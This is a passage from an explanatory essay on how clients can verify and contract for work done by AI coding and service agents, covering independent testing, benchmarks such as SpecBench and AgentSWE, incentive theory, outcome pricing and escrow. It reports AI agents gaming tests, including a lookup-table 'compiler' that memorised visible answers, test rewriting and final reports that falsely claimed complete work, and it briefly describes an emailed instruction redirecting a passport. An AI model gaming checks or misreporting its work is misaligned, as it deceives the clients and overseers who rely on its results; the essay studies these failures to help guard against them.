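A client who has to check every draft will soon want someone else to do it. The cheapest option is another AI agent, or even the agent that did the work. Contracts between people limit how far builders may judge their own work, and some of the reasons apply to agents too.

### Independence between people

A contractor that tests its own work benefits from easy tests, because it gets paid when they pass. It also tends to test only what it thought of while building. A programmer who forgot that some residents have no email will probably forget to test that case.

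The British testing schedule lets the contractor run the tests anyway, under the client's supervision. For systems where a failure could be very costly, engineers often go further and use independent verification, in which a separate team examines the work. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 describes three kinds of independence:

- **Technical:** the testers did not help to build the system, and they form their own understanding of the problem.
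- **Managerial:** the testers belong to a separate organisation and choose for themselves what to examine and how.
- **Financial:** the builder does not control the testers' budget, so it cannot stop the testing by cutting off the money.

Separate teams can still make the same mistake. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the finished programs vote on each answer. The vote removes errors only if the teams make different ones. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in 1986, by running independently written programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists reasons including similar designs and shared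 misreadings of ambiguous specifications.

### Leniency and shared blind spots

An agent earns nothing when a test passes, but it can still be lenient towards its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software and rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. They measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. A score of 1 means that every passing patch got a higher rating than every failing one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

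A model's ratings scored 0.99 when it saw the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the patch one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. The ratings of bad patches rose the most. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably help. A client can therefore avoid much of this leniency by starting a new session for the review.

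A new session does not remove blind spots, because the same model is likely to misread the same sentence in the same way. Switching to another company's model helps only somewhat, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers.

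Adding more judges has diminishing returns for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula for correlated measurements converts n judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Hossain and colleagues also estimate that the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They recommend checking the judges against a small set of examples with trusted answers.

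Blind spots also get into the tests that agents write. If an agent builds a booking page that should close each slot after ten households but closes it after eleven, and then writes a test by reading its own code, the test may well expect eleven. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84% of the tests written by models that saw faulty code confirmed the fault, 2.98% caught it, and the rest did neither.

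Writing the tests from the specification, before any code exists, avoids this problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models' tests caught more faults when the expected results came from the specification, but that people still had to check those results. For the booking page, an official could check the line "the eleventh household finds the slot closed" in a few seconds without reading any code.

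### Anthropic's sprint contracts

In March 2026 Anthropic described a system that gives building and testing to separate agents, all based on its Claude models. The engineer who built it had found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. Making a separate evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making a builder critical of itself. The system has three agents:

- The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoids detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in them would spread to everything the generator builds.
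- The generator writes the application in sprints, one feature at a time.
- The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and marks it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each has a minimum mark, and the sprint fails if any mark falls below it.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator negotiate a "sprint contract". The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. They exchange files until they agree, and the generator writes code only after that.

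The engineer asked in one sentence for a program for making old-fashioned video games. The planner turned this sentence into 16 features spread over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. A single agent given the same sentence produced a program that looked reasonable, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. In the three-agent version, the engineer could play the game, although a wall too high to jump blocked the way. The three-agent run cost over 20 times as much as the single-agent run.

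At first, the evaluator tested superficially. When it did find real faults, it dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work, much as the managers in Queensland moved faults from level 2 to level 3. The engineer read its logs for decisions that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, and after several rounds of this its marks were reasonable. The evaluator's standards therefore came from a person. It still missed faults in less obvious features.

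The engineer removed the sprints and their contracts when using a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluator now tested the application only after the generator had finished building it. In a four-hour run that cost $124, the agents built a program for composing music. The evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the model cannot do the task reliably alone.

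This is a developer's own account of a few runs, and the engineer who built the system also judged the results. The comparison does not isolate the effect of testing, because the planner gave the three-agent run a much fuller specification. Twenty solo runs would have cost about as much as the three-agent run, and the best of them might have worked.

A sprint contract resembles a statement of work with acceptance criteria, but the client is not a party to it. If the planner misunderstands the request, the generator and the evaluator can agree on 27 precise criteria for the wrong product.

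### StrongDM's scenarios

StrongDM makes software for controlling access to computer systems. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), its co-founder Justin McCarthy describes a team of three whose rules forbid humans from writing or reviewing code.

The team first relied on ordinary tests stored with the code, but an agent could pass a narrow test with a useless function that always returns "true", or rewrite the tests to match the code if it could edit them. The team replaced these tests with scenarios, which describe from start to finish how someone would use the software. It often keeps the scenarios outside the code, where the agents that write the software can't see them. Agents also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs so that scenarios can run thousands of times an hour.

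A language model then judges the results. The team's measure, "satisfaction", is the share of all observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user:

satisfaction = runs judged satisfactory / all runs observed

The share of successful runs is a suitable measure for software that behaves differently from one run to the next, but like Ye and Tan's weighted score, it can hide a serious failure. Suppose the council runs each of its 20 booking-page scenarios 50 times. If the scenario for a resident without email fails every time and the others always succeed, satisfaction is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The council would need a minimum for each scenario as well as an overall one.

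In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the scenarios to testing by an outside team, which is expensive but effective. He visited StrongDM in October 2025 and was impressed, but he has doubts about the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the more basic objection that the same kind of technology is used to write the code and to decide whether it works. A human tester is useful partly because they make different assumptions and mistakes from the person who wrote the code. That difference shrinks when a model does both jobs. The article adds that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, so a customer who is given a score cannot tell whether it is good enough.

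The results on correlated errors support this objection. Hiding the scenarios from an agent stops it from building just to pass them, but does not address mistakes that the builder and judge share. People at StrongDM still choose the scenarios, which brings in some human assumptions. It is hard to tell whether that is enough, because McCarthy's account includes no satisfaction scores and no count of faults that customers found.

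### The gap between visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can mislead a client. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The agent received the full specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The held-out tests combined those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test did both in one query. The held-out tests added no requirements beyond the specification. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

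Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever model they used, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. Among the runs with the widest gaps between the two (the 90th percentile), the gap, Δ, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some long programs had small gaps. Models with greater general ability had smaller gaps. The study did not include today's newest models, which may do better.

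The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The agent used an existing compiler to compute the right outputs for the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each answer in the table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A client who orders several versions and keeps the one that scores best on the visible tests could make the same mistake.

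Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two pass rates as "reward hacking", their term for specification gaming, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones does not by itself prove reward hacking. The cause matters little to a client deciding whether to accept the work, because the database is unusable either way.

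Showing the agent more tests did not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points.

The choice of held-out tests also matters. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 hard programming problems and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. These hidden tests were the same kind as the visible ones and were not very good at detecting gaming. Three solutions passed every test by a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general, while some honest attempts failed a single held-out test. A language model that read the finished code did better, with one false alarm and no known misses on problems with sound tests. The comparison is rough because the sample had only 12 confirmed cases of misconduct. But held-out cases that combine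 features are probably more useful to a client than a random share of the visible tests.

### AgentSWE

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to how a client would accept work. It tests coding agents on building other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers or one that repairs faulty software. There are 25 tasks: ten to create an agent from nothing, ten to add features to an existing one, and five to improve an agent's score on a known test.

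For the first two kinds, the coding agent receives a written requirement and two sample cases, which a client could supply. It can submit versions and get feedback on the sample cases. When it finishes, the researchers freeze the delivered agent and run it on six held-out cases, which cover parts of the requirement that the samples leave out. Work that does not start, takes too long or produces no readable result scores zero. A language model marks the rest out of 100 against criteria based on the requirement. It judges what the delivered agent did, not how good its code looks.

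Five models took part in the main comparison, with these results:

| Kind of task | Best average for any model | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Create an agent | 19.1 out of 100 | 20 of the 50 runs scored zero |
| Add features | 31.6 out of 100 | One of the five models never submitted anything |
| Improve an agent | 4.7% of the possible improvement | 9 of the 25 runs made the agent worse |

Scores on the sample cases were a poor guide to scores on the held-out cases. Eleven of the runs that created an agent finished with at least 90 on the samples but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. Reading the code could not replace running it either. A model reviewed the code of all the created agents, and when Wang and colleagues excluded the weakest builder, the agents that scored zero looked about as good as the others.

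Six of the agents' 42 final reports on created agents contained a claim that the records contradicted. All six described the work as complete, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure was false. A client can therefore take an admission of failure fairly seriously, but still has to check a claim of success.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of sample cases on two tasks. With no samples, the average was 0 for translating papers and 4.2 for making slides. With two, the averages rose to 34.3 and 33.5. Adding two more made no difference to the translation average but lowered the slides average to 15.2. Each condition had only three runs, so the drop may be due to chance, but the benefit of the first two samples was large.

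The low scores should be treated with some caution. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the tasks, which the researchers reviewed, but it also competed as a builder and marked the created agents. Independent testing is meant to avoid this overlap of roles. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 13.7 on creating agents, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but its blind spots could still have affected the marking. Results also varied widely between repeated runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at one task. GPT-6 Astra, which did well in *SWE-Clar*, did not take part.

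### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

Held-out tests check only the requirements that someone has written tests for. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human judgement.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The agent could not see the tests that the projects' programmers had written, and it passed them in 38% of runs. METR's staff then examined 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. The code usually lacked adequate tests or documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks, so the agent's work still had some value.

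In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches came from five models and covered 95 tasks in three projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, without being told whether an AI or a human had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. An agent whose patches were approved as often as the human ones would score 100%.

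Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke the project's style rules, some damaged other code, and some did not solve the problem. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR does not claim that the gap reflects a lasting limit on what agents can do.

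Human reviewers can also be inconsistent, since these maintainers approved only 68% of the work that their own projects had once accepted. A written criterion such as "new functions have documentation" would reduce that inconsistency, and the agent could follow it from the start.

### Publishing the criteria and hiding the cases

Hiding tests has a disadvantage, because a contractor who knows all the acceptance criteria can plan its work around them, set a price and check its own work before delivery. If the council tested the booking page against a criterion it had never mentioned, the contractor could fairly refuse to pay for the repair.

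A client loses by rejecting good work, even though an agent cannot complain of unfair treatment. OpenAI found this problem in tests that researchers use to compare coding agents. Programmers on real software projects had written each test to check one particular change, and some tests were too strict and could fail a different solution that met the request equally well. A client who hid such a test would blame the agent for missing a requirement that nobody had stated.

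Disclosing every test, on the other hand, lets the agent pass by memorising the answers, as the compiler made from stored answers shows. The sensible compromise is to publish every criterion with an example or two and hide the cases used to check it, as *SpecBench* and *AgentSWE* do. The agent then knows everything it has to achieve but can't memorise the answers.

The sales manager could divide up her catalogue criteria like this:

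| Criterion the agent sees | Example the agent sees | Held-out case |
|---|---|---|
| One catalogue per household, meaning all customers who share an address and flat number | Anna Berg and A. Berg, both at 4 Mill Lane | Two customers in different flats at the same street number |
| None for anyone who has refused post, according to the customer file or the refusals spreadsheet | Joan Pike, whose "no post" box is ticked | A customer whose refusal appears only in the spreadsheet |
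| One for every other household that has bought something in the past three years, including in the shop | Tom Hale, who ordered by post last month | A household that has bought only in the shop |

The second held-out case is fair only because the criterion mentions the spreadsheet. To check the other cases, the manager can give a colleague the criteria and the held-out cases without her answers, and ask what should happen to each customer. If the colleague disagrees with her, the criterion probably needs rewriting before the agent sees it. As a similar safeguard, *SpecBench* includes for each task a finished program that passes all the tests.

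The manager can choose twenty tricky customer records from the real file, write down the right result for each, and keep the list where the agent can't access it. If she sends back a faulty mailing file with the names of the customers the agent got wrong, those cases are no longer hidden, so she should save some of the twenty for the next delivery.

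## Milestone payments, warranties and penalties

The sales manager's hidden cases check only what she thought to write down. Acceptance tests in a contract are limited in the same way, and no set of them covers everything the client wants, such as code that another programmer can easily change. Contracts therefore also give the contractor a financial reason to take care over work that nobody checks on delivery.

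### Reasons to do work that no test covers

Suppose the council pays £60,000 for its booking page and accepts it on 1 May. While building it, the contractor could have spent £1,000 making sure that the page would still work when the clocks change in late October. No acceptance test covers this. If the fault would come to light with probability p and then cost the contractor L, the extra work pays for itself only if

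p × L > £1,000

Contracts have several ways of raising p or L:

| Device | How it works | Effect on untested work |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone payment | The council pays £20,000 after each of three stages | Small, because payment depends on the tests, but a fault found early can hold up later payments |
| Retention | The council keeps back 5% of the price (£3,000) for six months after acceptance | The contractor may lose this money if a fault appears, and the council already holds it |
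| Liquidated damages | The contract sets a sum in advance for a particular breach, such as £200 for each day of delay | None, unless the contract names the breach |
| Warranty | The contractor repairs faults free of charge for a set period | Careless work costs the contractor money later, if the fault appears in time |
| Termination | The council can end the contract after a serious breach | The contractor could lose its profit on the remaining stages, but has nothing left to lose after the last one |
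| Reputation | Future clients ask past clients about the contractor | Covers anything a past client noticed, with no fixed time limit |

A 90-day warranty that ends in July gives the contractor no reason to prevent a failure in October, but retention for six months does. If there is an even chance that the page will fail in October and the council would keep the £3,000, the contractor can expect to lose £1,500 by skipping work that costs £1,000. The council might still be able to claim damages after the warranty ends, but claiming for a small fault can cost more than it recovers.

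Payments can also cause disputes. An unpaid milestone invoice helped end IBM's contract with the insurer CIS. A contractor that owes £200 for each day of delay may skip work that won't be tested to finish on time.

### The two-task problem

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why paying for one part of a job can harm another. It starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. One teacher in South Carolina had given her geography classes the answers to state tests to improve her performance rating.

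A small example shows how the problem arises. A contractor divides its effort between e1, which the acceptance tests measure, and e2, which they don't. On the booking page, e1 might go into the listed features and e2 into wording that elderly residents can follow. The contractor's cost is

C = ½(e1² + e2²) + 0.5·e1·e2

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the last. The final term means that work on one task makes work on the other more costly, because both use the same people's time and attention.

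The contractor also takes some pride in its work, worth 1 per unit of effort on either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for motivation of this kind because people do some work without extra pay. The client then adds a bonus of w for each unit of e1. The contractor chooses e1 and e2 to maximise

(1 + w)·e1 + e2 − C

It stops adding effort to a task when one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

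- for the tested task, 1 + w = e1 + 0.5·e2
- for the untested task, 1 = e2 + 0.5·e1

The second equation gives e2 = 1 − 0.5·e1. Putting this into the first gives 0.75·e1 = 0.5 + w, so

e1 = 2/3 + 4w/3 and e2 = 2/3 − 2w/3

| Bonus w | Tested effort e1 | Untested effort e2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With a bonus of 1, the contractor works harder overall and triples its effort on the tested features, but stops working on the wording. It takes as much pride in the wording as before, but the bonus has made its time worth more on the tested features. A client who looks only at the test results would conclude that the bonus had worked.

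How large the bonus should be depends on what the untested work is worth. Suppose a unit of tested effort is worth b1 to the client and a unit of untested effort is worth b2. If the contractor does not mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives a best bonus in this example of

w = b1 − 0.5·b2

If tested and untested effort are each worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5. If untested effort is worth twice as much as tested effort, the client should pay no bonus. So the less of the job the acceptance criteria cover, the less the contractor's pay should depend on meeting them.

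This result holds only when the tasks compete for effort. If spending time with residents helped the contractor improve both the features and the wording, the final term in the cost could be negative, and a bonus on e1 would increase both kinds of effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the theory to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a contractor cannot easily sacrifice it to finish sooner. Another plausible reason they mention is that homeowners often change the design, which would cancel any agreed date.

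They also suggest splitting the work so that one person, given strong incentives, does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The council could pay a fixed price for the features and hire a designer by the day for the wording.

### Who can lose money when an agent does the work

An AI agent has no money to lose, so a bonus or a fine cannot influence it in the way the model describes. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that giving agents legal duties would not by itself give them a reason to care about breaking those duties. The people or companies behind an agent may still be liable.

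For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to pay is the reward a developer uses in training, which makes behaviour that scores well more likely. The developer sets these rewards before the client's job begins, and the client cannot renegotiate them. If the scores came only from tests that the model could pass without doing the rest of the work, it may have learned to concentrate on the tested part. The comparison is loose, because an agent does not get tired and may be able to do both the tested and the untested work well. But a client can make the same mistake with a prompt such as "Get these two tests to pass", which mentions only the tested part of the job.

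Restrictions carry over to AI agents better than pay does. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, an employer can forbid competing activities when the main work is too hard to measure and reward. Limiting an agent's permissions does the same, and it works whether or not the agent cares about money.

Milestone payments, warranties and penalties have to apply to the agent's provider or the firm that deploys it, and the provider's incentives depend on how it charges. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) warns that payment per token rewards long answers and unnecessary reasoning, and that a provider can also save money by secretly using a cheaper model. A subscription removes the reward for length, but *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that it can encourage a provider to save money by lowering quality. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) explains that a user who gets a poor result cannot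 tell whether the provider deliberately reduced the quality or the result was bad luck.

One remedy is to check more closely when a first result looks suspicious. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that if an inspection is cheap enough and reveals which model the provider used, the provider gains nothing by switching to a worse one. In some cases, both sides do better under such a contract. But the sales manager probably lacks the power to negotiate payment by results. Providers currently set most of the terms, and *Teaming Up with AI* warns that in a market with few sellers, only powerful buyers might be able to negotiate such payment.

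An employer can also put money at stake for the person who approves an agent's work. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models a fine F on whoever approved a defect, with

p × F = the damage the defect causes

Here p is the chance that an audit finds the defect. If the employer audits half of the deliveries and each audit catches half of the defects, p is 0.25, so a defect that costs $200 to fix would carry a fine of $800. The calculation is the same as for the booking page, but it applies to a reviewer, who, unlike the agent, minds losing money. The fine could also make reviewers reject good work to protect themselves.

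Software vendors can avoid much of this risk through their terms. As the Stanford Law School article on StrongDM points out, vendors sell AI-built products "as is", with almost the same liability limits they have used for decades. Lawyers wrote those terms for software that people had built, tested and reviewed, but the terms now also cover code that no human has read. The article suggests a warranty tied to satisfaction scores or the number of scenarios the vendor tested, and says nobody had yet offered one. Insurers have no category for pricing such software, and investors would see the warranty as liability the company did not have to accept.

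### Paying for each resolved query

Vendors do charge by result in customer service. Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions, costs $0.99 per "outcome", with 50 outcomes included in a base plan of $49 a month. The business pays at most once per conversation. An outcome is usually a "resolution", but it can also be a handover to staff that the business has set up in advance.

A customer can confirm a resolution by replying "that helped". But if the customer says nothing for 24 hours after Fin's last answer, the conversation counts as an "assumed resolution" and the business pays for it. The business also pays when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. This is a form of deemed acceptance based on the silence of the customer rather than of the business that pays.

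The definition has some protections for the business. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Fin removes the charge. There is also no charge if the customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question, because Fin has not yet given an answer. An earlier version of Fin's pricing page did not mention this exception.

Other vendors use different definitions, as Zendesk's help pages, HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* show:

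| Vendor | What counts as resolved | Does silence count? | What prevents a charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer confirms the answer or asks for nothing more | Yes, after 24 hours | The customer asks for more help, even later in the same conversation |
| Zendesk | The customer asks for nothing more, and a language model judges the request resolved | Only if the model agrees, after 72 hours | The model disagrees, or a person has to finish the job |
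| HubSpot | The agent shares a source or performs an action | Yes, after 72 hours | The customer asks for a person within 72 hours |
| Atlassian | The agent gives a complete answer, and a language model judges the conversation resolved | The model decides | Free at present, with a charge per resolution planned |

HubSpot's rule is easy to measure but far from what the business wants. Sharing a help article satisfies the first part even if the article does not solve the problem. Negative feedback after the 72 hours does not change the result. A staff member stepping in without the customer asking for a person does not by itself prevent the charge.

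Zendesk's extra check is stricter, but the vendor runs it and earns money when a conversation passes. The language model also receives only the text of the conversation, which can show that the agent promised a refund but not whether the refund arrived.

A business also has to distinguish the figure it pays for from the figure it sees in reports. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) says that since May its automated resolution rate has included "contained" conversations, in which the customer asked for nothing more but the model did not confirm a solution. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 500 are verified, 200 are contained, and the other 300 are small talk or end with a person. The old rate would be 50% and the new one 70% for the same work, but Zendesk would still charge only for the 500 verified conversations.

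In the two-task model, e1 is ending a conversation without a request for more help, and e2 is solving the customer's problem. A vendor could increase e1 by making it hard to reach a person. None of these documents shows that a vendor does so, and Fin gives up revenue when its agent passes a frustrated customer to staff. But a business should check e2 for itself, for example by calling a random sample of the customers whose conversations it paid for. If a fifth of them still had their problem, each solved problem would have cost about $1.24 rather than $0.99.

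The refund for a returning customer covers only the fee. If a resident follows wrong advice from the council's agent and is fined for leaving a sofa on the pavement, the 99-cent refund does not cover the fine.

### Escrow and penalties between agents

Several researchers want to automate payment and penalties, partly because they expect agents to hire other agents. Most of their proposals use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work meets a condition. The third party can be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the money automatically. In *The Agent Economy* (2026), the hiring agent puts the payment into a smart contract. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it completed a computation, and the smart contract checks the proof and pays.

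Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) note in *Agentic Settlement Protocol* that agents can already pay for online resources in a single exchange, but that the payment is final. This doesn't suit purchases the buyer may need to cancel, such as a hotel booking for next month. Under their protocol, the seller gives a quote, the buyer's money goes on hold for a limited time, and the seller either collects it after fulfilling the order or returns it.

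Tomašev and colleagues add a penalty by requiring the agent to deposit a stake before it starts a job. The work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and deposits a matching sum. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the agent loses its stake. An agent that abandons a job may also have to pay the extra cost of hiring a replacement. The client also has obligations, such as paying compensation if it cancels the task. An error found after the challenge period would still lower the agent's reputation score.

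Reputation is easier to manipulate in these markets than between firms. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) finds that in markets where agents have no lasting identity, stakes can deter misconduct but may also make honest work more expensive.

Suppose an agent's owner could gain $50 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught. If a good reputation is worth $20 in future profits, a stake of $80 is enough to deter cheating, because the owner would lose $100 if caught, which is an expected loss of $50. If the owner can start again under a new name, the reputation is worth nothing and the stake has to be $100. Honest owners then also have to lock up $100 for every job.

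Someone also has to decide whether the work deserves payment. In a protocol from the company Virtuals, a separate evaluator agent inspects the work before the money is released. The security survey *SoK* (2026) objects that this moves the problem of trust to the evaluator. An attacker who controls the evaluator can make it approve fraudulent work or reject good work. The survey suggests remedies such as requiring evaluators to deposit their own stakes and using committees of evaluators. Committees help less if their members tend to miss the same problems.

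*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that an agent that breaks its limits should forfeit the payment in escrow plus a penalty that grows with the seriousness of the breach, but it leaves the details to future work. Whatever the details, the money at stake belongs to a person or company. Losing it may persuade the owner to repair or replace the agent, but the loss comes too late to affect the run that went wrong.

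### Payment on a formal proof

Ciliberto and colleagues want to prevent breaches instead of punishing them. In their system, published in October 2026, the two sides write their contract in a language that a computer can check. The contract contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that releases the payment when the agent meets it, and conditions for ending the contract. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the money and controls the agent's tools. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will respect every clause. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

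In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- Bookings may cost no more than €2,000 in total, including fees.
- Every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.

The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee for the agency. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The agent requests a rating and gets 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded answer, then books a hotel rated 8 for €900. The agent later receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, but the Airlock blocks this. The agent also claims the fee before the consulate has granted the visa, and the claim fails. Once the bookings and the visa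 are in place, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

For each action, the agent has to prove a statement of this form:

for every state s′, if D(i, s, s′) then C(s′)

Here s is the current state, i is what the agent enters into the tool, and D describes every state s′ that the tool might produce. C means that all the clauses hold. For example, after spending €900, the agent can prove that a booking capped at €1,100 stays within the budget, but not one capped at €1,101. The agent often sees only part of the current state, so its proof must cover every state consistent with what it sees.

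The system stops the family from refusing to pay for completed work and the agency from collecting the fee early. It also works when the agent is dishonest, because the Airlock checks the action whatever the agent's reasons for it. But it relies on D being true, much as the A320's braking logic relied on its assumptions about the runway. If a booking service can charge more than its description allows, a valid proof does not guarantee that the trip will stay within budget.

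Some clauses also need judgement. Both sides choose a language model before signing to rate the hotels, and its ratings are treated as correct. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating. They have checked their main guarantees by computer, but have not yet tested whether agents can find the proofs in time or finish useful work at a reasonable cost. Automatic compensation, such as a refund when payment records do not match, is also still an open question.

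The most important limit is that enforcement, as Ciliberto and colleagues put it, "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". For example, the family's contract could demand a flight and a hotel but not require both to be for the same city and the same week. The agent could then prove that it had met every clause and collect its fee for a trip nobody could take. They suggest using other agents to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for bad results the clauses would allow. The family could then notice the missing requirement and fix it before signing.

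## Disputes over work that met the wording but not the purpose

If a travel agency met every clause of its contract but the trip was useless, the family that paid for it could sue, and a judge would have to decide whether meeting the clauses was enough. Courts have often faced this question. Three well-known cases, two about IBM computer systems and one about the pipes in a country house, show how far judges will look past a contract's wording to its purpose.

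### A milestone with no criteria

CIS General Insurance, then part of the British Co-operative Group, ran its business on old computer systems it shared with the Co-operative Bank. The bank was leaving, and CIS could not afford to run the systems alone, so in June 2015 it hired IBM to replace them. IBM was to charge £50.2 million for the new system and an estimated £125.6 million to run it for ten years, according to the High Court judgment in *CIS General Insurance Ltd v IBM United Kingdom Ltd* (O'Farrell, 2021). IBM missed the 2016 launch dates for home and motor insurance.

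IBM's contract set payments by milestone. Most milestones marked progress on the system, but five, called Application Gates, covered software licences. The last, Application Gate 5 (AG5), was worth about £2.9 million including tax and was due at the start of January 2017.

The odd name came from a late change to the draft. CIS had to satisfy its regulator that it held enough capital, so it asked to move some spending into later years, and IBM arranged finance for the licences. The draft called the instalments "software payments". CIS's negotiators disliked the term because it suggested that CIS would own the software, and IBM agreed to rename them on the understanding that nothing else changed. In the final payment table, AG5 was "Application delivery phase 5", which looks like a stage in building the software.

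By January 2017 the system was still far from launch, and CIS's chief executive refused to authorise the payment. But the table listed no acceptance test for AG5 and no earlier milestone that IBM had to complete first. Under the contract, the implementation plan was supposed to set criteria for milestones without acceptance tests, but it contained none for AG5. This differs from the Queensland Health dispute, where the two sides had criteria and relaxed them one by one.

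CIS argued that it had bought the licences to sell insurance, so the payment could not be due until the new system launched and it could start selling through it. O'Farrell accepted that the software was no use to the business before launch, but held that this could not displace the plain meaning of the table, and that IBM had earned the payment by supplying the licences. The two sides could have made AG5 depend on the launch but had not. Their emails from 2015 also showed that both understood the gates as licence costs. CIS had even paid the fourth gate in April 2016, after IBM had missed a delivery date, because its finance manager considered it "not a delivery gate as such".

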